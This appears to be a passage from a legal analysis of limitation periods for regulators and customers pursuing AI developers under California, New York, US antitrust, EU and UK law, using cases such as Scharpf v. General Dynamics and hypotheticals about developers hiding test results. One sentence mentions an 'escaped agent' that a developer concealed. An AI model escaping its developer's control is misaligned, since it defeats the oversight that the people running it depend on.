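Whether a regulator sues in time can depend on exactly what it had reason to suspect. News reports had covered the theft in 2013, but the judge who first considered the evidence found that they didn't mention any failure by Experian to notify consumers. An Experian representative had told Congress that the company knew whose data had been stolen and would protect those people. That statement was corrected on 18 March 2014 to say that Experian didn't know whose data had been stolen. If the four-year limit started then, the City Attorney sued 12 days before it expired.

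A regulator investigating an AI developer could make the same distinction. Publicity about one escaped agent doesn't necessarily give the state reason to suspect that the developer hid an earlier one. But California requires less knowledge than *Merck* does. The period starts once the plaintiff suspects wrongdoing, or should suspect it, even if it can't yet prove the details. In its November complaint against OpenAI, the state alleged that the company had withheld information about other incidents, so the state would struggle to argue that it had no suspicion about those incidents until later.

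An SB 53 violation might also support an unfair competition claim. In *Cortez v. Purolator* (2000), the California Supreme Court allowed four years for an unfair competition claim based on a labour law with a shorter limit. The state could therefore probably bring such a claim after the one-year limit under SB 53 expired, although no court has confirmed this. The maximum penalty would be $2,500 per violation instead of $1 million, so the state would need to prove 400 violations to recover as much as it could for one under SB 53.

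False advertising is another possible claim if the developer used misleading safety claims to sell its product. Section 338 allows three years from discovery for such cases, but it lists the Attorney General alongside district attorneys and other local prosecutors, so a developer could argue that the period starts for all of them when any one finds out. Public nuisance, the other claim in the state's suit against OpenAI, has an advantage because under California law the passage of time can't legalise a public nuisance that actually obstructs a public right.

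### New York's likely periods

Under New York's general rules, the Attorney General probably has three years from the violation to seek a RAISE Act penalty. Section 214 of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules sets that period for most penalties created by statute, and it has no discovery rule to delay the start until the violation is found. A developer that publishes a false system card on 1 February 2027 would therefore be safe from a penalty after 1 February 2030. This is an inference, since the act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

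The Attorney General has six years to sue under Executive Law section 63(12), which covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. Publishing several false system cards might qualify, but a single false statement in one card might not. The law's remedies are mainly court orders and the recovery of money, so they may not replace the RAISE Act's penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

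### Agreeing to stop the clock

In a tolling agreement, a possible defendant agrees to pause the time limit for suing it for a fixed period. A developer may prefer this to an immediate lawsuit because it can try to persuade the regulator that it did nothing wrong. The regulator gets time to finish its investigation. Staff warned in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis that, without such an agreement, a one-year limit might force the Attorney General to sue before the facts were clear.

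Suppose the state has until 1 September 2027 to seek an SB 53 penalty. On 1 June 2027, it signs an agreement with the developer that pauses the time limit for 18 months. The remaining three months start to run on 1 December 2028, so the new deadline is 1 March 2029. Under California law, the developer must sign the agreement for it to be valid, and an agreement made before the deadline can extend that deadline by no more than four years.

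Five days after the trial judge in the Experian case excluded the penalties, the City Attorney learned that Experian had allegedly signed a tolling agreement with the state Attorney General. The judge refused to reconsider, finding no admissible evidence that the agreement existed. Agencies investigating the same developer should ask one another about tolling agreements at the start. Each agreement should name every agency that can rely on it and every company in the developer's group, and should state the laws it covers and the dates on which the limitation period pauses and resumes.

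### Using requests and subpoenas in time

The European Commission can extend its time limit without the developer's consent, because its own requests restart the five-year period. If it never leaves more than five years between steps, its deadline is five years after its latest step or ten years after the conduct ended, whichever comes first.

A request sent six months after a skipped test adds only six months to the original deadline, while one sent after four and a half years adds four and a half years. But test logs and old model versions may be lost during such a long wait, so the Commission should ask for the evidence early and send another request before the period ends if it still needs time.

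In the United States, subpoenas and civil investigative demands generally don't pause the time limit for suing. California's subpoenas to OpenAI may have produced evidence, but they probably didn't give the state more time to sue. If a developer delays its answers and refuses to sign a tolling agreement, the agency has to sue before the earliest deadline a court might apply.

### Pleading continuing and separate violations

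In a complaint, a regulator can describe the same concealment as one continuing violation or as a series of separate ones. Alleging a continuing violation may bring older conduct within the limitation period, but the court might impose only one penalty. Alleging separate violations can lead to more penalties, though the oldest violations may be too old to penalize.

SB 53 gives the state opportunities to use both approaches. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) notes that large developers must regularly report their assessments of risk from internal use. Suppose a developer sends the state eight quarterly summaries that each misleadingly omit the same failed test, and the state sues a month after the last. Under a one-year limit without a discovery rule, the state could sue over only the last four, for a maximum penalty of $4 million. If a court treated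 all eight as one continuing violation, the suit could cover the full two years, but the maximum might be only $1 million. With a discovery rule, the state might recover up to $8 million.

The state should plead a continuing violation and separate violations as alternatives from the start. In a case that Tushnet (2012) describes, three California district attorneys first alleged that E\*Poly Star had committed a continuing violation, then asked to amend their complaint to allege separate ones. The company objected that the two positions were inconsistent.

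An agency that relies on the discovery rule should state in its complaint when and how it learned of the violation, and why reasonable diligence wouldn't have revealed it sooner. It will need its own dated records to support this, including records of tips it decided not to pursue. The developer will look for any earlier email or referral that should have made an official suspicious.

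## Time limits for secret agreements

Suppose two AI developers agree on 1 June 2026 to keep the results of a class of cyber tests out of their system cards. On 30 June 2028 they drop the agreement and go back to deciding separately. Nobody outside the companies knows until 1 March 2033, when a newspaper publishes messages between their heads of safety. Prosecutors, regulators and customers have different deadlines, and in this case the customers may have more time than the authorities.

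### The basic periods in the United States

Under 15 U.S.C. § 15b, a customer who overpaid because of an illegal agreement has four years to sue for damages. State attorneys general who sue for their residents under federal antitrust law have the same four years. The period starts when the defendant's act injures the customer, even if the customer doesn't find out until later.

An agreement that lasts for years can injure the same customer many times. In *Klehr v. A.O. Smith* (1997), two dairy farmers sued over a silo they had bought 19 years earlier. They relied on a racketeering statute, but the Supreme Court explained the antitrust rule for comparison. Each time a new act under the agreement injures the customer, such as another sale at an inflated price, a new four-year period to sue starts for that injury, but this doesn't revive claims for older injuries.

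Suppose a bank buys a one-year licence from one of the developers every June from 2026 to 2028, and overpays by $10,000 each time because it doesn't know about the withheld results. If it sues in January 2032, only its claim for the June 2028 licence is in time. With triple damages, it could recover $30,000. If the bank can show that the developers fraudulently concealed the agreement, it could recover $90,000 for all three licences.

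Prosecutors have five years to bring criminal charges. In *United States v. Kissel* (1910), the Supreme Court treated a conspiracy as continuing until its members achieve their aim or abandon it, so the five years start only then. In *Grunewald v. United States* (1957), the Court held that the conspirators' secrecy alone doesn't make a later cover-up part of the original conspiracy, so keeping quiet afterwards doesn't extend the period.

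A federal antitrust case, but not an investigation alone, suspends the time limit for private claims about the same conduct until one year after the case ends. The length of the suspension isn't added to the normal four-year limit. Suppose a customer's claim accrues on 1 June 2028 and would normally expire on 1 June 2032. If the Justice Department sues in 2030 and the case ends on 1 June 2033, the customer has until 1 June 2034 to sue. If the case instead ends in December 2030, the suspension ends in December 2031, before the normal deadline, so the normal deadline still applies.

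### Three standards for fraudulent concealment

A claimant who missed the four-year deadline can try to prove fraudulent concealment, in which case the period starts only when the claimant discovers the violation or should have. Wynn (2025), in *Scharpf v. General Dynamics Corp*, the majority opinion of a federal appeals court, sets out three elements:

1. The defendant fraudulently concealed the facts behind the claim.
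2. The claimant failed to discover those facts within the normal period.
3. The claimant exercised due diligence.

Courts have used three standards for the first element. The most generous is the self-concealing standard, under which the claimant only has to prove a violation that depends on deception. A judge in an earlier case explained it with two crimes involving vases. Selling a fake vase as an antique is self-concealing, because there is no crime without the deception. Stealing a real vase and leaving a replica in its place is not, because the thief uses the replica only to hide the theft. The best argument for this standard is that the victim of a well-kept secret needs extra time whether or not the wrongdoer took further steps to protect it.

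Price fixing usually fails this test, since competitors could fix prices openly. An agreement to withhold test results is a harder case, because it requires the developers to hide the results but not the agreement itself. They could announce that neither of them will publish any cyber tests.

The strictest standard requires concealment "separate and apart" from the conspiracy, such as forging a log to mislead an investigator. The best argument for this standard is that Congress chose to start the four-year limit at the injury. Nearly all conspirators keep their plans secret, so if ordinary secrecy were enough, the limit would nearly always start at discovery. But it can be hard to say which acts are separate. In *Supermarket of Marlinton v. Meadow Gold Dairies* (1995), a dairy official testified that he had met competitors away from the office to fix milk prices, and had filled in his expense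 reports so that nobody would learn of the meetings. The false reports could count either as part of the conspiracy or as a separate act.

Most appeals courts use an intermediate standard. The claimant must prove affirmative acts of concealment, but these can be part of the conspiracy itself. The case for this standard is that defendants who took active steps to avoid detection shouldn't benefit from the delay they caused, whether they took those steps during the meeting or afterwards. It is hard to decide whether merely avoiding a written record counts as an active step.

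### Scharpf v. General Dynamics

Susan Scharpf worked as a naval engineer from 2007 to 2013, and Anthony D'Armiento from 2002 to 2004. In October 2023 they sued many of the largest American warship builders and naval-engineering consultancies, along with a recruitment agency. They alleged that the companies had agreed not to recruit one another's engineers, and that this had held down pay across the industry since at least 2000. A company could still hire an engineer who applied unprompted. One executive said a competitor would call to tell him "We didn't poach him" when it hired someone this way.

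The engineers said they had learned of the agreement only in April 2023, through interviews with people in the industry. Several called it a "gentlemen's agreement", and one recruiter said companies called competitors "friends" if their staff were off limits. General Dynamics, Huntington Ingalls and others denied wrongdoing, according to MarineLink's *Recruiter to Cooperate in Deal with Workers Suing Major US Shipbuilders*. The recruitment agency, Faststream, settled without paying anything or admitting liability, and agreed to hand over communications and pay data going back to 2000.

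Neither engineer had worked for any of the defendants since 2013, so their claims were timely only if the defendants had fraudulently concealed the alleged agreement. Judge Anthony Trenga dismissed the suit in April 2024, reasoning that by keeping an agreement unwritten, the companies had merely failed to admit wrongdoing.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and four other states, reversed his decision on 9 May 2025 by two votes to one. Judge James Wynn wrote that it would make no sense to punish conspirators who take notes and shred them but reward those who are careful never to take any. Leaving an agreement unwritten counts as concealment only if the companies did it to avoid detection, since people also leave things unwritten because it's easier to talk. Wynn thought that intent was easier to infer if an agreement had clear rules, lasted a long time, involved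 many companies or was obviously illegal, and the alleged agreement fitted all four descriptions.

Chief Judge Albert Diaz dissented. He thought the majority was in effect applying the self-concealing standard. In his view, the engineers had described an agreement that was unwritten from the start, so their evidence of secrecy showed only that a conspiracy existed. "Simply put, the vase was always fake," he wrote. He also objected that the engineers hadn't said when the companies made the agreement or who was involved. He thought the majority had excused the engineers from any diligence, although they alleged visible signs of collusion, such as similar pay at different companies during a shortage of engineers.

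Wynn's comparison with shredding is persuasive, because conspirators who shred documents and those who write nothing down are both trying to leave no evidence. But Diaz is right that few conspirators write down their agreements, so many more old claims will now survive a motion to dismiss. The companies can still win later if the evidence shows they had an innocent reason for not writing anything down.

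In September 2025, the companies asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In General Dynamics' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, they argued that the ruling lets claimants seek triple damages for decades of conduct and conflicts with decisions in three other circuits. For example, the Sixth Circuit held in *Carrier v. Outokumpu* (2012) that "simply meeting in secret" isn't enough. Scharpf replied that the Fourth Circuit had never treated an unwritten agreement as sufficient by itself, according to Law360's *Naval Architect Says 4th Circ. Got No-Poach Ruling Right* (2025). In General Dynamics' *Reply Brief for Petitioners*, the companies quoted passages from the ruling that appear to do so, and a leading set of jury instructions that describes the ruling the same way.

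The conflict is narrower than the companies claim. In *Carrier*, the Sixth Circuit accepted security rules "to prevent a paper trail" as an affirmative act of concealment. A firm instruction never to write anything down is similar to such a rule.

On 12 January 2026 the Supreme Court invited the Solicitor General to give the federal government's views, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *General Dynamics Corp. v. Scharpf*. The suit had already resumed in the trial court, where Trenga rejected the companies' remaining arguments for dismissal in November, Law360 (2025) reported. Law360's *Shipbuilders Cut Deals to End No-Poach Claims* (2026) reported that Huntington Ingalls, Marinette Marine and Serco affiliates settled in March. In April a judge allowed another engineer to join the suit, according to Foretek's *Shipbuilders Lose Bid To Block New Plaintiff In No-Poach Suit* (2026). This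 engineer had worked in the industry more recently, so some of the new claims may not depend on fraudulent concealment.

The engineers then dropped their claims against General Dynamics. The company's lawyer, Verrilli (2026), told the Supreme Court on 18 May that the other defendants had settled in principle or were negotiating. He asked it to hold the petition until the trial court had approved the settlements and the case was moot, with nothing left to decide. General Dynamics would then ask the Court to vacate the Fourth Circuit's ruling so that it would no longer be binding precedent.

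The Supreme Court can vacate a ruling when a case becomes moot before the Court can review it. But in *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994), the Court held that a party that settles normally gives up its claim to this remedy. General Dynamics argues that it never settled and that it lost its chance of review because of the engineers' decision. That puts it in a better position than the companies that settled. But the engineers could point out that General Dynamics agreed to be dropped from the suit. *Engineers Drop General Dynamics From No-Poach Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that both sides signed the stipulation.

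In August a judge refused to make the engineers pay millions of dollars of General Dynamics' costs and legal fees (Lotshaw, 2026, *Va. Judge Sinks General Dynamics' Fee Bid For No-Poach Suit*). On 18 November the company asked a judge to exclude its naval architects from an $8 million settlement (Foretek, 2026, *General Dynamics Seeks To Exclude Workers From $8M Deal*), so the settlements seem to have been unfinished. By late November there was no public sign that the Supreme Court had acted on the petition or vacated the ruling. The ruling apparently still binds federal trial courts in the Fourth Circuit. Even if the Supreme Court vacates it, *Marlinton*, the 1995 decision Wynn relied on, will remain.

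Most leading AI developers are based in California, where federal courts follow the Ninth Circuit. That court has held that withholding information from someone differs from actively misleading them. But in a 2015 suit over an alleged no-poach agreement among animation studios, a federal judge in California gave weight to claims that executives had deliberately met in person or spoken by phone to avoid leaving a record.

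A single phone call about one test would be weak evidence of concealment even in the Fourth Circuit, because it involves few people and no lasting rules. The developers might also have believed that their agreement was lawful safety cooperation. A two-year agreement with code words or a false answer to a direct question would be much stronger evidence. In *E.W. French & Sons v. General Portland* (1989), the Ninth Circuit found concealment by companies that had denied fixing prices and sent price information to competitors in unmarked envelopes.

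### When a customer should have known

A customer who had good reason to suspect an agreement can't wait for proof. In the Fourth Circuit, the duty to inquire starts only when claimants believe they may have been harmed and know who is responsible. The table applies this approach to news about AI developers, though no court has ruled on these situations.

| What becomes public | Must customers inquire? | Reason |
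|---|---|---|
| Two developers drop the same test in the same month | Probably not | Competitors often copy one another lawfully |
| They also give the same false reason, just after their heads of safety met | Possibly | The facts suggest contact, but not necessarily an agreement |
| An employee tells a newspaper that the two companies agreed to hide test results | Probably | The report identifies the companies and the conduct |
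| The Justice Department sues both companies over the agreement | Yes | Customers can read the allegations and check what they bought |

News of a related lawsuit doesn't always start the limitations period. For example, *Buist v. Anthropic* was filed in September 2026 over the proposed AI slowdown. If developers were exposed in 2033 for hiding test results, they might argue that *Buist* and OpenAI's public remarks about weeks of work with its rivals should have made customers suspicious in 2026. Customers could answer that those reports concerned the pace of development, not the withholding of results. Customers would have the better argument unless the complaint or later evidence in *Buist* mentioned the tests.

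Direct contact with investigators makes it much harder for a plaintiff to claim ignorance. In *GO Computer v. Microsoft* (2007), the Fourth Circuit ruled against a company whose representative had met Federal Trade Commission investigators years before it sued. One investigator had told him that Microsoft's conduct looked like "a textbook case of abuse of monopoly power".

A suspicious customer should ask the developer a precise question in writing, such as "Did you discuss withholding these results with any competitor?" In *Pocahontas Supreme Coal v. Bethlehem Steel* (1987), a mining company had asked only why a buyer was refusing some deliveries and paying so little. The Fourth Circuit called this a "timid inquiry" and found neither diligence nor concealment. A false answer to a precise question would help prove both. If the developer refuses to answer, the customer should keep investigating,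 because the four-year limit may already be running.

### EU fines and damages

Article 25 of Regulation 1/2003 gives the European Commission five years to fine companies for a cartel. For a continuing infringement, the period starts when the infringement ends. As under the AI Act, the period runs even if the infringement hasn't been discovered, investigative steps restart it up to an overall limit of ten years, and court challenges pause it.

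Restarting the period is easier in a cartel case, because a step by either the Commission or a national competition authority is enough. The period restarts for all participants once the authority notifies one of them, so a request sent to one developer would also restart it for the other, even if the other knew nothing about the request. After the time for fines has passed, the Commission can still declare an infringement if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, which could help customers who want compensation.

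Article 10 of Directive 2014/104 requires EU countries to give those customers at least five years to sue. The period can't start until the infringement has ended and the customer knows, or could reasonably be expected to know, what the companies did, that it broke competition law and harmed the customer, and who was responsible. An investigation by a competition authority suspends or restarts the period. A suspension lasts until at least one year after the authority's decision becomes final or the authority closes the case.

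In *Volvo and DAF Trucks* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the time limit for suing a cartel of truck makers started when the Commission published a summary of its decision, rather than when it announced the fines in a press release. The press release came out in July 2016, and the summary appeared in the EU's Official Journal in April 2017. A Spanish truck buyer sued almost a year after the summary. Spanish law had allowed only one year for such claims, so the buyer would have been too late if the period had started with the press release. The Court reasoned that press releases contain less detail than summaries and that the Commission doesn't write them to inform victims of their legal position.

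In *Heureka* (2024), the Court applied similar reasoning to Google's abuse of a dominant position, which was not a cartel. A Czech price-comparison site had sued over Google's treatment of rival shopping services. The Court held that the limitation period couldn't start until the infringement ended. After that, publication of the summary of the Commission's decision could normally start the period, even though Google was still challenging the decision in court, because a Commission decision binds national courts unless the EU courts annul it.

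In *Nissan Iberia* (2025), the Court of Justice reached a different result for decisions by national authorities. Spain's competition authority had penalised a group of carmakers in 2015 for exchanging confidential information, and the carmakers had challenged the decision. The Court held that the period for damages claims couldn't start until the decision was final, because before then it didn't bind the courts hearing those claims.

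These cases favour victims, but they leave companies exposed to claims for a very long time. EU countries may set a general absolute time limit if it leaves victims a realistic chance to sue. Germany's is normally ten years from when the claim arose and the infringement ended, though an authority's investigation suspends it.

Where no authority has acted, the court has to decide what the customer could have known from other sources. A rumour that "several labs" have an understanding probably wouldn't be enough, but published messages that name two developers and describe the withheld tests might be. The customer may also need to learn which products the agreement affected before it can tell whether it was harmed.

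### Deliberate concealment in the United Kingdom

The UK's Competition Act sets no limitation period for fines by the Competition and Markets Authority. Customers in England and Wales have six years to claim damages. For older cartels, section 32 of the Limitation Act 1980 delays the start of this period if the defendant deliberately concealed a relevant fact. The six years then begin when the claimant discovers the concealment or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

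Under section 32, a deliberate breach of duty also counts as deliberate concealment if the victim is unlikely to discover it for some time. English courts therefore don't need to distinguish, as American courts do, between a secret agreement and an extra act to hide it. It is enough that the companies knew what they were doing was wrong and the victim was unlikely to notice.

However, English law may expect the victim to act earlier than EU law does. Gemalto, which bought chips for smart cards, sued Infineon and another chip maker in July 2019 over a cartel. The European Commission had announced formal charges in April 2013 and fined the chip makers in September 2014. In *Gemalto v Infineon* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the six-year time limit had started by the time the charges were announced, so Gemalto was about three months late. For the time limit to start, Gemalto needed only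 a reasonable belief that there had been a cartel, strong enough to justify taking legal advice and collecting evidence, even if it didn't know whether it would win.

Schedule 8A of the Competition Act governs competition claims where both the infringement and the loss occurred on or after 9 March 2017, so it would cover an agreement made in 2026. The six-year period starts when the infringement ends or when the claimant knows, or could reasonably be expected to know, the essential facts, whichever is later. An investigation by a competition authority suspends the period. *Gemalto* remains a useful guide to how English judges assess a claimant's knowledge, although the Schedule's wording is closer to the EU directive's. Section 32 still applies to other claims, such as a customer's suit for deceit over a false system card.

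### Who could still act in 2033

The table shows the position on 1 March 2033 for the agreement that began in June 2026 and ended on 30 June 2028. It assumes that the agreement was unlawful, that both developers sold affected models in all three jurisdictions, that nobody had reason to suspect anything earlier, and that the published messages give customers enough information to sue.

| Who | Deadline if secrecy makes no difference | Position on 1 March 2033 |
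|---|---|---|
| US prosecutors | 30 June 2033 | Four months left, if the agreement was a crime |
| US customers | Four years after each purchase, so June 2032 at the latest | Too late, unless they prove fraudulent concealment; then 1 March 2037 |
| California Attorney General, under the Unfair Competition Law | June 2032 | 1 March 2037, under the discovery rule |
| European Commission | 30 June 2033 | Four months left to fine them or restart the period; no later than 30 June 2038 |
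| EU customers | Not applicable, because knowledge is part of the rule | At least until 1 March 2038, unless a national long stop falls earlier |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | None | Can still investigate and impose a fine |
| Customers in England and Wales | Not applicable, because knowledge is part of the rule | 1 March 2039 |

The Commission couldn't realistically complete a cartel case by the end of June 2033, so it would need to extend its deadline by sending one of the developers a formal request before then. American prosecutors can't extend their deadline that way and would have to bring charges within four months. They might not, because they don't usually prosecute this kind of agreement. The Justice Department could bring a civil suit for an injunction, which has no limitation period, but it would have to show a risk that the developers would repeat the conduct.

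If the newspaper published the messages in September 2033 instead of March, prosecutors and the Commission would be too late to punish the agreement, but the UK authority could still act. Customers' deadlines would fall six months later, because their time limits start at discovery.

The date the agreement ended matters just as much. Suppose one developer told the other in January 2028 that it was pulling out, and began deciding independently. The conspiracy would have ended then, because a conspiracy needs at least two members, and the deadlines for criminal charges and a Commission fine would have passed in January 2033. If both developers were still withholding results under the agreement in June 2030, those deadlines would move to June 2035. Investigators should look for the message or decision that ended the agreement, and check whether either company then published results it had been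 withholding.

An earlier leak could also shorten the time customers have to sue. Suppose a newspaper reported on 1 February 2029 that the two heads of safety had agreed to hide cyber results, and a court later found that the report should have prompted customers to inquire. The four-year period for claiming US damages would end on 1 February 2033, a month before the messages appeared. Customers in England might have until February 2035. An EU court might decide that the first report contained too little detail to start the period.

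Suppose an executive deleted the messages in 2030, but a colleague had kept copies. Under *Grunewald*, the deletion probably wouldn't give prosecutors more time, because the agreement had already ended. But it would help American customers, since even the Ninth Circuit would probably accept destroying evidence as an affirmative act of fraudulent concealment. It would help customers less if they had already seen the 2029 article, because they would still have to show that they had been diligent.
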